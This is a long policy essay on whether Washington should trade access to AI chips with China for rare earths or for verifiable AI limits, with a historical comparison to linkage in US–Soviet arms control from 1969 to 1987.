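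CSIS backs its rule with a historical claim, that before the recent shift American officials "never" treated export controls as bargaining chips. There is some support for this. The Congressional Research Service reports that former officials saw the 2025 deals as a possible break with the past practice of rejecting Chinese efforts to negotiate on such terms. A case from the 1970s also fits the rule. President Jimmy Carter at first favoured selling Moscow a powerful American computer, the Cyber 76, but the government refused the licence after Defense Department scientists raised the alarm, as Time reported. An earlier model in the same series ran much of the American defence system. (Alperovitch is therefore wrong that nobody in the 1970s even considered selling the Soviets supercomputers.)

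The word "never" is still too strong. An extract from Henry Kissinger's memoirs in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* describes his policy as insisting on Soviet restraint abroad in return for "trade arrangements or technology exchanges", though a technology exchange need not involve controlled goods. Carter's response to the sentencing of Soviet dissidents in 1978 is a clearer counterexample. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* reports that he cancelled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Rand computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, although the trials had not changed the security risk of selling it. He also made exports of oil technology subject to licence. Heritage Foundation's own *Strategic Trade with Moscow* (1982) discussed President Reagan's economic and technology sanctions on the Soviet Union as American "leverage" in the Polish crisis.

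CSIS could reply that Carter and Reagan were responding to a change in an adversary's behaviour, which its rule allows. But if any behaviour counts, so does releasing rare earths, and the rule would permit the deal that CSIS criticises. To rule that deal out, CSIS has to limit "behaviour" to conduct that affects how dangerous the goods are, and Carter's treatment of the Tass computer was not a response to conduct of that kind.

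Cold War law gives some support to a narrower version of the claim. Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow* explains that the law distinguished national security controls from foreign policy controls, which a president could use to further American diplomacy more generally. American officials may have been unwilling to trade away the first kind while using the second as rewards and penalties. Even this version is hard to reconcile with events in 2018, when Trump wanted to lift an export ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Li, in the South China Morning Post, quotes him calling the move "reflective of the larger trade deal" he was negotiating with China. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross later denied any connection and described the settlement as an enforcement action, according to FreightWaves' *White House sending mixed messages on ZTE deal*. The ban punished one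 company rather than restricting a technology generally, but Trump was willing to include relief from it in a trade negotiation.

### What refusal costs

The main reply to the critics is that every control does diplomatic damage, whether or not anyone acknowledges it. The Biden administration presented its chip controls as a security necessity, but Beijing saw them as economic coercion. When the United States extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, China responded two weeks later with sweeping controls on rare earths, and the two governments then suspended these measures together. Refusing from the start to discuss the subsidiaries rule would not have prevented the retaliation, and refusing to suspend it might have prolonged the dispute.

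Harding and Smith's proposals show how hard it is to avoid making concessions. They want China to keep its rare-earth controls suspended indefinitely, but they oppose any American move to slow, pause or roll back export controls. China suspended its controls as part of a truce in which the United States paused one of its own. They call tariff rates negotiable but advise against lowering them for now, which leaves Washington with little to offer. Their long-term answer is to build mineral supplies outside China, but American factories would still need Chinese rare earths in the meantime.

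Refusing to bargain can also mean turning down a good deal to keep a control that is not working. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that chip smuggling is reportedly widespread and that it is outdated to treat American chips as a permanent chokepoint. If Chinese developers can get the chips anyway, the ban protects less than its defenders claim. Lifting it is also worth less in a negotiation, because China will not concede much for permission to buy what it can smuggle. The strength of both points depends on how many chips are smuggled, since a route that supplies thousands cannot replace legal orders of hundreds of thousands.

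The irreversibility argument holds up best against these replies, but it applies mainly to physical chips traded for promises that China can withdraw. It gives much less reason to refuse a one-year suspension of a rule, or remote access that a provider can cut off. The credibility argument is strongest for chipmaking equipment, because American controls on it depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. The incentives argument is sound in principle, but a refusal to bargain deters Beijing only if Beijing believes it will last, and after the H20 deal, convincing Beijing of that would take years of consistent policy.

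Washington can keep export controls out of bargaining and still talk to Beijing about them. CSIS itself recommends talks on common standards for adding goods and companies to control lists, checking who uses the goods, and applying controls abroad. Under its rule, the United States can also loosen a control when a rival's conduct makes the goods less dangerous. If China accepted limits on dangerous AI and the United States could verify its compliance, that could qualify.

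## The case for trading chip access only for limits on AI

A government can be willing to negotiate over chip access but still refuse to trade it for magnets, soybeans or restraint over Taiwan. Under this approach, a form of substantive linkage, China could obtain chips only by accepting an AI agreement, which might cap the size of training runs, let inspectors into data centres or require developers to report serious incidents.

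Under CSIS's rule, Washington would wait for the danger to fall before loosening a control, while supporters of this approach would offer chips to reduce the danger.

### Proposals for conditional access

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), an early version, took its name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on promoting the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The paper proposed that the United States and its allies form a club with three obligations. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and cloud computing away from non-members that might undercut the rules. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing its hardware supply. O'Keefe thought the threat would work because the United States and its democratic allies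 contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. He left open whether China could join.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building on existing export controls. An international agency would certify that a country regulates advanced AI properly, and only certified countries could import the best chips. Governments would first register each chip under a unique number, then track chips from owner to owner with random audits, and later require security features in the hardware. Belfield models the scheme on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but points out that chips have fewer suppliers. Each item on the main nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while for many steps in making AI chips, only one to three companies can do the work.

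The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans, published a far stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requiring approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so companies have already built systems that exceed it. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Countries that joined could use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, and countries that refused would face export controls and possibly sanctions. China would help run this agreement from the start, whereas in O'Keefe's plan it would have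 to ask a club of American allies for admission.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

Schemes that trade chip access for limits on AI would be hard to sustain if Washington also traded access for soybean purchases, because a country that can get chips by buying soybeans has little reason to admit inspectors.

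Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants both chip controls and cooperation with China, which is different from wanting to trade one for the other. In a September 2026 essay he called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he also urged governments not to sell China advanced chips and to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, explains that the United States can risk slowing down only if something slows China at the same time. On this reasoning, controls partly substitute for a Chinese promise to slow down, so Washington has less reason to give them up in return for one.

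### Why the subject of the trade matters

In the earlier invented example, looser chip controls were worth −4 to the United States and +7 to China, and rare earths were worth +6 and −3. Suppose China could also accept a verified limit on AI training, worth +9 to the United States and −5 to China.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for rare earths | +2 | +4 |
| Chips for an AI limit | +5 | +2 |
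| Chips for both | +11 | −1 |

In these figures, the harm from the chips is fixed, but a limit on AI could reduce it. If inspectors can stop China from using the chips for the most dangerous kinds of training, the harm to the United States might fall from 4 to 2, which would raise its gain from the AI deal from 5 to 7. Getting rare earths would not reduce the harm. The AI deal also has a larger margin for error. If the chips turn out to do 8 units of harm, the United States would still gain 1 from the AI deal but would lose 2 from the rare-earth deal.

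However, a limit on training would still allow many military uses of the chips. China's armed forces could comply fully with a limit on large training runs and still use American chips for logistics planning or weapons design, which were among the reasons US officials gave for the controls in 2022. Chip controls and limits on AI address the same danger only to the extent that Washington fears advanced AI rather than the Chinese military's use of ordinary computing.

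Supporters also argue that Washington could release chips in stages, each after verifying China's compliance. If it delivered them all at once, China could abandon the limit, keep chips worth 7 and avoid the loss of 5. Washington could instead divide the chips into four quarterly batches and ship each one only after inspectors had confirmed three months of compliance. China would then bear a quarter of the loss before it received each quarter of the chips. Washington could also release chips in batches in return for soybean purchases, but under a limit on AI, the records in a chip registry of the kind Belfield proposes would both show where the chips are and help inspectors look for forbidden training.

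This arrangement weakens at the end, because after the fourth batch China would have all the chips and could leave. O'Keefe warned of the same problem with his club, where a country might defect and "still walk away with shared assets". Washington could keep newer chips in reserve, so that China would always lose something by leaving. It could also sell only chips with built-in features that enforce the agreement.

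Engineers have proposed several ways to build such chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes mechanisms inside a chip that would let governments check how others use their chips without seeing their secrets, and that could also enforce rules automatically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which an internationally approved program checks an AI model's inputs and outputs, and the chips compute only when they receive a signed confirmation of the check. The paper rates the system's feasibility as medium and estimates that the work would take one to four years.

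Such a chip would partly answer the objection that Washington cannot recall hardware it has delivered. But O'Keefe cautioned that nobody yet knew how well these mechanisms would withstand a well-resourced adversary, and a government with years of physical access to a chip would be one. If the mechanisms only verify compliance, other countries still have to respond when one breaks its promise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that the other members would retaliate through other channels, probably including ending their own compliance, which would make the world more dangerous for everyone.

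### What a spent concession costs

Washington can make a given chip concession only once. If it has given China access to a chip in return for soybean purchases, it cannot offer the same access for an AI agreement. If that makes an AI agreement less likely, the lost chance counts against the soybean deal.

In the example, the rare-earth deal gives the United States a guaranteed gain of 2. If it holds out for the AI deal, it gains 5 with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing. Holding out has the higher expected gain when 5*p* is greater than 2, so *p* must be above 40 per cent. If the AI limit also reduced the harm from the chips, as described above, the gain would be 7 and the threshold would fall to about 29 per cent.

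The 40 per cent figure assumes that waiting does no harm, which is unlikely while factories are short of magnets. If the delay did the United States harm valued at 1, the AI deal would need a 60 per cent chance of success. The figure also assumes that the rare-earth offer disappears if the AI talks fail. If there were an even chance that Beijing would still be willing to trade rare earths afterwards, and the delay did no harm, the threshold would drop to 25 per cent.

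Beijing would rather trade rare earths, because that deal is worth 4 to China and the AI deal only 2. It will therefore avoid discussing AI for as long as Washington accepts rare earths. The approach works only if Beijing believes that Washington will keep refusing such trades, and the H20 deal made that harder to believe.

The last row of the table shows that the chips alone are not enough to get both concessions, because China would end up 1 worse off. But if Washington also offered a tariff cut worth 2 to China, China would gain 1 overall and the United States could have both the rare earths and the AI limit. The argument for saving chips for AI is therefore strongest when Washington has nothing else that Beijing wants. When it has something else, such as tariff cuts, it could trade that for the rare earths and keep the chips for the AI agreement, which would still follow the rule.

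Critics of the December 2025 decision to sell H200s believe Washington made a very bad deal. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Trump had won a trade truce from Xi in October without offering American chips, then agreed to sell them six weeks later with no apparent Chinese concession in return. If selling chips gains nothing, even a small chance of trading them for an AI agreement is a good reason to wait. But The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China did not want the chips, in which case the United States lost little bargaining power by offering them.

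In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said a formal agreement might be "near impossible", as quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected a slower pace and that nobody could verify its promises. President Trump dismissed efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. A mutual limit would also bind American companies, so an administration that thinks this way would not value it at 9 and might not want it at all.

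On this evidence, the chance of a broad agreement in the near future looks well below 40 per cent. A narrow agreement is more likely but worth less. Suppose a promise to report AI incidents is worth 3 units to the United States. If Washington loses 4 units by making a chip concession in return, it ends up 1 unit worse off. Supporters would have to match the size of the chip concession to that of the limit. They could perhaps offer a few thousand hours of remote access in return for incident reports and keep large chip sales for an agreement with inspections.

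### Would Beijing see AI limits as containment?

Chinese officials have already accused Washington of using national security as a pretext for holding China back. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". The same newspaper's *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. If Beijing believes this, it will count an AI limit as a heavy loss, and in the example the chips could not make up for a loss above 7.

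But the Global Times was attacking a plan that would have kept chips from China, and Beijing might react differently to one that offered them. There is some evidence that it would once have considered a link. According to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), former Biden administration officials say that at AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on safety to the removal of American chip controls. The Chinese officials made this demand without offering specific limits, so it does not show what Beijing would have given in return.

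Beijing's view of the agreement would also depend on its terms. A limit that applied only to countries behind the United States would confirm China's suspicions, and Salib and Goldstein's warning about permanent second place also supports equal terms. Scher and colleagues would apply the same thresholds to both countries and give both a seat on the governing council, and they admit that this would cede the American lead in AI. That makes the trade harder to sell in Washington, where many supporters of chip controls want to preserve that lead.

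China may also want some limits for its own sake. Xi said in July 2026 that the world must keep AI under human control, although he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". The research group Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers were publishing about 60 per cent more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025, but that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported any safety test results with a release in the past year. If Beijing came to fear advanced AI as much as some American researchers do, it might put its loss from a mutual limit at 1 instead of 5, and Washington could obtain the limit for a much smaller concession than chip access.

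This possibility supports an argument for keeping AI safety entirely separate from other bargaining. The September column in The Korea Times rejects any package deal and insists that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips." It proposes that each government show the other what it fears from AI and what it is doing about it, in talks kept apart from economic competition. If Washington offers chips for safety measures, Beijing has a reason to hold back measures it might have taken anyway. The Geneva talks showed this risk, because China's demand made progress on safety depend on progress on chips.

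Supporters can reply that governments will exchange information without getting anything in return, but are much less likely to accept inspectors or stop a training run on those terms. A negotiator could therefore hold basic safety talks without conditions and offer chips only for commitments China would otherwise refuse. The two approaches conflict mainly when the negotiator cannot tell which commitments those are.

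### Are chips worth enough to China?

Any bargain over chips depends on how much the buyer wants them. In the example, China values chip access at 7. If that value fell below 5, China would lose by accepting the AI limit, but it would still gain from trading rare earths for chips as long as the value stayed above 3. A supplier that waits too long for an AI agreement could therefore find that it can still trade its chips for rare earths but no longer for a limit on AI.

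Chatham House argues that chips are already losing value as leverage, and not only because of smuggling. Developers now improve AI through better algorithms and model designs as well as more computing power. DeepSeek, for example, built a competitive model through better memory management and synthetic data, although Chatham House accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. The benefits of AI also depend increasingly on how widely people use it, and smaller models that need fewer chips can be enough for wide use. Chatham House would add other controls, including thresholds on training, restrictions on what users can ask powerful models to do, and identity checks on cloud customers.

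More efficient software also weakens the limits on AI that the trade would secure, because a cap on the computing power used in training gives less protection if a developer can build a dangerous system with fewer chips. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. That would require much more intrusive inspection, and China would probably demand more in return. Belfield says the case for his institutions would be much weaker if computing power stopped driving AI progress.

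Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that a shortage of American chips will make China invest more in its own. It adds that Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, which would help it sell data centre chips there once their quality caught up. Brookings would let Nvidia and AMD sell China very capable chips, though not their best, to weaken the incentive to replace them. On this view, holding out for an AI agreement damages Washington's own position.

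The Carnegie Endowment replies to Brookings that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the chip controls, and that Beijing would make customers keep using Huawei products whatever Washington allowed. Events in 2026 support this. When the United States offered H200s, Beijing let only a few Chinese companies buy them and capped the quantities, and Nvidia took a $400 million charge on unsold stock. But Beijing's restraint also suggests that it would not concede much to get the H200, so Carnegie's argument offers little support for trading that chip for a limit on AI.

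Sales figures suggest the same. The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. Chip controls did not come up in the AI talks of September 2026, and Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes the change in Beijing's attitude since 2022 to growing confidence in domestic chips. These signs are easy to misread, however. American controls and Chinese purchase caps both reduce Nvidia's sales, regardless of what Chinese developers want to buy. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, suggests that both governments avoided discussing controls because domestic pressure made it too risky to appear to make a concession.

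Chinese companies also continue to go to great lengths to use American chips. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* takes chip smuggling as evidence that China still depends on them. Chinese developers also rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and American officials and companies accuse them of training their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. Companies would have less reason to do this if domestic chips were good and plentiful enough. But smuggling, renting and distillation each reduce what China would concede for legal access.

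Rhodium Group has estimated how the US advantage in AI computing capacity might change, comparing all the capacity installed in the United States with all the capacity available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. If Washington took a transactional approach and let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the US advantage would peak at 7 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it would fall to 5 to 1, or to 3 to 1 if China expanded its own chip production. If Washington instead stopped smuggling, restricted remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, the advantage in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. By 2030 it would be 17 to 1 if Chinese production grew slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it grew quickly.

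These scenarios suggest that China's need for chips will not necessarily shrink with time, though they do not measure what it would concede to get them. Washington could have more to offer in 2030 than in 2026 if enforcement is strict and Chinese factories progress slowly, but it would do better to bargain early if they progress fast. Scher and colleagues also favour moving quickly, because they expect delay to make the chip supply chain less concentrated and harder to monitor.

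In both of Rhodium Group's scenarios, a coherent policy requires Washington to close off indirect access to chips first. It took a step towards this in November 2026 with a rule that restricts the remote supply of computing power to Chinese companies from overseas data centres and requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of smuggling. China might concede more for legal access as a result of such measures, but Triolo said in September that Chinese officials regarded any new controls as a breach of the Busan truce and would respond with tighter restrictions on rare earths.

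## Linkage in US–Soviet arms control, 1969–1987

Between 1969 and 1987, the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons while the two countries backed opposing sides in Vietnam, the Middle East and Africa. Some American officials favored linkage, which meant making progress on weapons depend on Soviet conduct elsewhere, while others wanted to keep the weapons talks separate. Washington tried both approaches with the same rival, which makes the record useful for comparing them, but too much else changed over those years for any single episode to show which is better.

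### Nixon's letter and the "safety valve"

In July 1968 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on limiting strategic weapons, meaning long-range nuclear forces and the defences against them. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia the next month, and the talks never took place (Garrity and Mahan, *Nixon and Arms Control*). When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, he had to decide whether to revive them.

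Nixon set out his approach on 4 February 1969 in identical letters to his secretaries of defense and state, which the State Department's Office of the Historian published in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. "The great issues are fundamentally interrelated," he wrote, and a crisis in one place could not coexist for long with real cooperation in another. By his account, the Johnson administration had sought agreements with Moscow where it saw a shared interest, and had tried to insulate them from conflicts elsewhere. Nixon thought this might be sound for cultural and scientific exchanges, but not for the most important issues. He wanted the timing of arms talks to reflect progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations over Vietnam, and he wanted to keep open, at least in public, the option of holding no talks.

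Nixon feared that Moscow would use arms talks as a "safety valve". If Soviet troops entered a neighbouring country, tension would rise, and people in the West who feared nuclear war would call even more urgently for arms control. Moscow could then ease the tension by agreeing to talk, without withdrawing its troops. Nixon pointed out that disarmament talks had followed the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 within nine months. He added that in 1968 Johnson had quickly agreed to see the Soviet ambassador, expecting to fix the date of a summit, but the ambassador had come to tell him about the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, gave the same reason for linkage in his memoirs, extracted in Time, recalling that every aggressive Soviet move had brought new appeals for arms control.

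Kissinger explained the policy to reporters on 6 February. He said that American officials in the 1950s believed political disputes caused the arms race, so they wanted to settle the disputes first. A later school of thought, to which he had belonged, treated arms control as largely independent of politics. Ten years of negotiation on that basis had produced some successes, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but weapons and tensions had both increased. Kissinger could easily name many incidents in the previous twenty years in which political causes had raised the danger of war, but found it hard to name one in which the balance of arms had done so. Nixon therefore wanted enough political movement to show good faith, though he did not insist on settling every dispute first.

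This was a loose form of linkage, and Nixon made it looser within two weeks. On 17 February he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that agreement on one issue did not have to wait for agreement on others. Two days later he assured congressional leaders that progress on one issue was not "a condition" of progress on another. But he warned Dobrynin that trouble over Berlin would make it harder to get the Non-Proliferation Treaty through the Senate, as the invasion of Czechoslovakia already had.

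The Soviets seemed receptive. Dobrynin brought a message that Kissinger read as an offer to move forward on the Middle East, central Europe, Vietnam, arms control and cultural exchange. "In other words, we have the 'linkage,'" Kissinger told Nixon. "Our problem is how to play it." The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting also quotes a State Department official who attended and thought the Soviets were uneasy about what linkage really meant. They had reason to be, since Nixon had told them that the issues affected each other but also that none was a condition of any other.

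By July 1969, the instructions to the American negotiator, Gerard Smith, showed little sign of linkage. In his *Letter From President Nixon to the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Nixon said that an agreement must preserve or improve American security, and that Washington must be able to detect Soviet cheating in time to protect itself. He set no condition about Vietnam or the Middle East. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November, before either conflict was settled.

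It is hard to say how much of the delay linkage caused. Nixon's February letter describes the Soviets as pressing for talks, but *The Prophet as Statesman*, Hardt's 1984 study of Kissinger's record, describes them as reluctant early that year. Either way, Moscow got the talks by offering to discuss its political disputes with Washington, without having to settle any of them.

### Tying missiles to missile defences

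The linkage that shaped the 1972 agreements was between offensive missiles and anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. If one side can defend itself this way, the other may doubt that its own missiles still deter an attack, and build more of them to get through. This was a substantive linkage because the number of missiles each side wants depends on the other's defences.

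The Soviet Union cared more about limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, and the United States cared more about limiting offensive missiles. The Soviet Union was quickly adding land-based missiles, including very large ones that might be able to destroy American missiles in their silos. The United States had stopped adding missiles, but it was planning Safeguard, an ABM system with up to twelve sites that was far more ambitious than the one the Soviets had built around Moscow. In December 1970 Moscow proposed an agreement on ABM systems alone, with offensive weapons left for later. Some American officials liked the idea because they thought neither side would feel pressure to add missiles once both had strictly limited their defences. Nixon and Kissinger disagreed because they saw Safeguard as their leverage for slowing the Soviet build-up, and an ABM-only agreement would have given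 up that leverage.

On 9 January 1971 Kissinger made Dobrynin an offer through a private channel that he and Nixon hid from senior American officials, including Smith. The United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started no new land-based missiles while the two governments worked on offensive limits. In February Dobrynin confirmed that the Soviet Politburo agreed in principle, though it still preferred to deal with ABM systems alone. Moscow accepted the basic terms in late April. The 1972 agreements, known as SALT I, were a treaty of unlimited duration restricting ABM systems and a five-year freeze on certain offensive forces.

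Linkage explains much of this result. Moscow wanted a limit on defences without a limit on missiles, Washington refused to separate them, and Moscow accepted both. Hardt considers the agreement a clear American success because it limited weapons the Soviets were developing and left the United States free to develop most of the weapons it was likely to want, including the MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads and aims each at a different target. But Nixon's leverage was fragile because many members of Congress opposed Safeguard, and he had to ask senators of both parties not to undercut him during the secret talks.

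Nixon and Kissinger also tied SALT to political issues in 1971. In 1969 they had proposed using Moscow's interest in arms talks to get political cooperation, but now they used political issues to get an arms agreement. Kissinger believed that Moscow badly wanted a settlement on the status of Berlin, and he was prepared to stall the Berlin talks even if this brought down the West German government. He said that if the Soviets would not move on SALT, Washington would "stonewall" on everything else. He also expected the opening to China to worry Moscow.

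Garrity and Mahan base this account largely on Nixon's secret recordings of his conversations. The tapes are good evidence of what he and Kissinger were trying to do, but not of which pressure, if any, influenced the Politburo. Nixon suspected that Soviet civilian leaders wanted better relations because of economic difficulties and their quarrel with China.

By then, Vietnam was barely part of the US–Soviet bargain. Nixon hoped that a SALT breakthrough would make North Vietnam more willing to negotiate, and Kissinger thought Hanoi would worry about what "side deals" Moscow was making, but they did not make SALT depend on either effect.

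### Did SALT restrain Moscow elsewhere?

Kissinger hoped that SALT and other agreements would give Soviet leaders such a large stake in good relations that they would avoid adventures elsewhere. Hardt concludes that this approach failed. The 1972 agreements did not stop the Soviet Union from tacitly supporting the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, sending military aid to Marxists in Angola in 1975 or invading Afghanistan in 1979. They did not slow its nuclear build-up either. Hardt thinks Moscow saw SALT as a detailed negotiation about nuclear arms and little more.

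These events count heavily against Kissinger's hopes, but they are a weaker test of linkage as a threat, because Washington did not carry out the threat. Five months after the 1973 war, Kissinger was in Moscow bargaining with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, over how many MIRVed missiles each side could have. The Soviets had little reason to fear that their conduct in the Middle East would lose them an arms agreement.

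Kissinger also had difficulty using other rewards and threats. Hardt describes a strategy of offering Moscow grain and high technology while threatening an arms race that the United States could win. But Kissinger could not grant or withhold trade as he saw fit, because American businesses were too eager to trade and Congress was too quick to restrict it. The public mood after Vietnam also made it hard to threaten a nuclear build-up.

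### How Congress took linkage over

The Soviet Union wanted most-favoured-nation status, which would have let its exports enter the United States at the tariff rates that most other countries paid. Kissinger planned to offer better trade terms in return for Soviet restraint abroad. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik instead demanded freer emigration, chiefly for Soviet Jews. Their amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 denied the status to communist countries that restricted emigration.

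Kissinger complained in his memoirs that people who had once dismissed linkage as a relic of the cold war now "went us one better". In the extract published by Time, he says that quiet diplomacy had raised Jewish emigration from 400 a year in 1968 to 35,000 by 1973, and that Moscow had promised to increase it to 45,000. Jackson kept asking for more. He wanted 100,000 emigrants of all nationalities and wanted the administration to specify which parts of the Soviet Union they should come from.

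Moscow refused to trade on these terms and in January 1975 abandoned the trade agreement it had made with Washington. Jewish emigration fell in the mid-1970s, rose to a record 51,320 in 1979 and dropped to 896 in 1984, according to a 1985 document in the Reagan Library. The amendment remained law throughout, so it cannot by itself explain both the record and the collapse. Emigration peaked in the year the two governments signed a second arms treaty, and it fell when relations were bad. Moscow seems to have adjusted emigration to suit its overall relations with Washington, which was closer to Kissinger's idea of linkage than to Jackson's.

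The figures do not prove that Kissinger's quiet diplomacy would have kept working, because Jackson's pressure may have contributed to the increase for which Kissinger took credit. Moscow had good reason to let more people leave while Congress was deciding on trade. But Jackson's approach was hard to adjust. A president negotiating privately can accept 45,000 when he had hoped for more, and neither government has to admit that it gave way. Once a senator has publicly demanded 100,000, Moscow can agree only by visibly giving in to him.

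A similar division lasted through the rest of the decade. Skinner (1994), in *Executive and Congressional Use of Security Linkage During the Late 1970s*, finds that members of Congress tended to tie issues together tightly, while executive officials usually treated them as part of a shared context. Skinner also argues that this linkage had as much to do with American arguments over defence as with Soviet misconduct. If so, some of it was never likely to change Soviet behaviour, because it was aimed mainly at Americans.

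### Angola and the Horn of Africa

The freeze on offensive weapons was due to expire in 1977, so the two governments began negotiating a second agreement, SALT II. In March 1974 Brezhnev proposed limits of 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger wanted a wider gap to make up for Soviet advantages in other weapons, and he expected Brezhnev to move further, but the talks stalled in April. Kissinger later wondered whether the cause was the Watergate scandal, the broader American debate or a decision Moscow had made for its own reasons.

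Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on an outline at Vladivostok that November, but it met strong opposition in Washington. Jackson had already pushed through a resolution calling for equal limits on both sides. His allies included Paul Nitze, who had left the American negotiating team in protest. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*, many people at the planning meetings Kissinger chaired in this period demanded proposals that nobody could negotiate.

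In early 1976 Kissinger went to Moscow and tried to trade progress on SALT II for the withdrawal of Soviet-backed Cuban troops from Angola. Before the talks a reporter asked Brezhnev whether they would discuss Angola. "Angola is not my country," Brezhnev answered. When Kissinger said he would raise it anyway, Brezhnev suggested that he discuss it with Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's aide. Kissinger told reporters afterwards that he had known he had "no bargaining cards". The Washington Post retold the story two years later, and the Federation of American Scientists reprinted it in *Linking SALT to Ethiopia or Unlinking It from Detente?*, the lead article of a special issue of its newsletter in April 1978.

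The attempt at linkage did not get the Cubans out of Angola. There was also no SALT II agreement that year, but linkage was probably not the cause. Georgi Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, blamed the American election of 1976. He wrote that the Republicans had sacrificed the agreement to appease the right and lost the election anyway, and claimed that some former members of the administration admitted this.

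President Jimmy Carter's administration faced much the same problem in the Horn of Africa after Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977. The Soviet Union sent Ethiopia weapons and advisers and supported the Cuban troops fighting on Ethiopia's side. In a speech on 17 March 1978, Carter warned that Americans would become less willing to cooperate with Moscow if it kept sending its own forces or "proxy forces" into other countries.

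Carter's officials publicly disagreed about whether this applied to SALT. On 1 March his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, said that Soviet intrusion into a local conflict would complicate both the negotiations and the ratification of any treaty. The next day, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told a Senate committee that there was no linkage between SALT and Ethiopia. On 7 April Brezhnev accused Washington of linking the agreement to other problems to pressure Moscow.

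It made little difference to what Moscow did. The Soviet Union went on supporting Ethiopia, and the two governments finished SALT II in 1979.

### The critics' case in 1978

FAS, which had about 7,000 members, mostly scientists and engineers, wanted Carter to stop linking SALT to Ethiopia. It first argued that linkage is a sign of weakness, because a government brings in a second issue only when it has no good answer on the first. When Carter wrote to the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, Washington insisted that human rights had nothing to do with SALT, while Moscow claimed that human rights and détente were connected. But when Washington had no answer to Soviet moves in Ethiopia, it began to talk about linkage too.

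This describes 1978 and Angola well, but it does not hold generally. In 1971 Kissinger used Berlin to press for SALT because he thought he had an advantage there, and Washington was not the weaker party when it tied textiles to Okinawa. A government may also be strong on one issue and weak on another, in which case linkage shows only that it is trying to use its strength on the first to make gains on the second.

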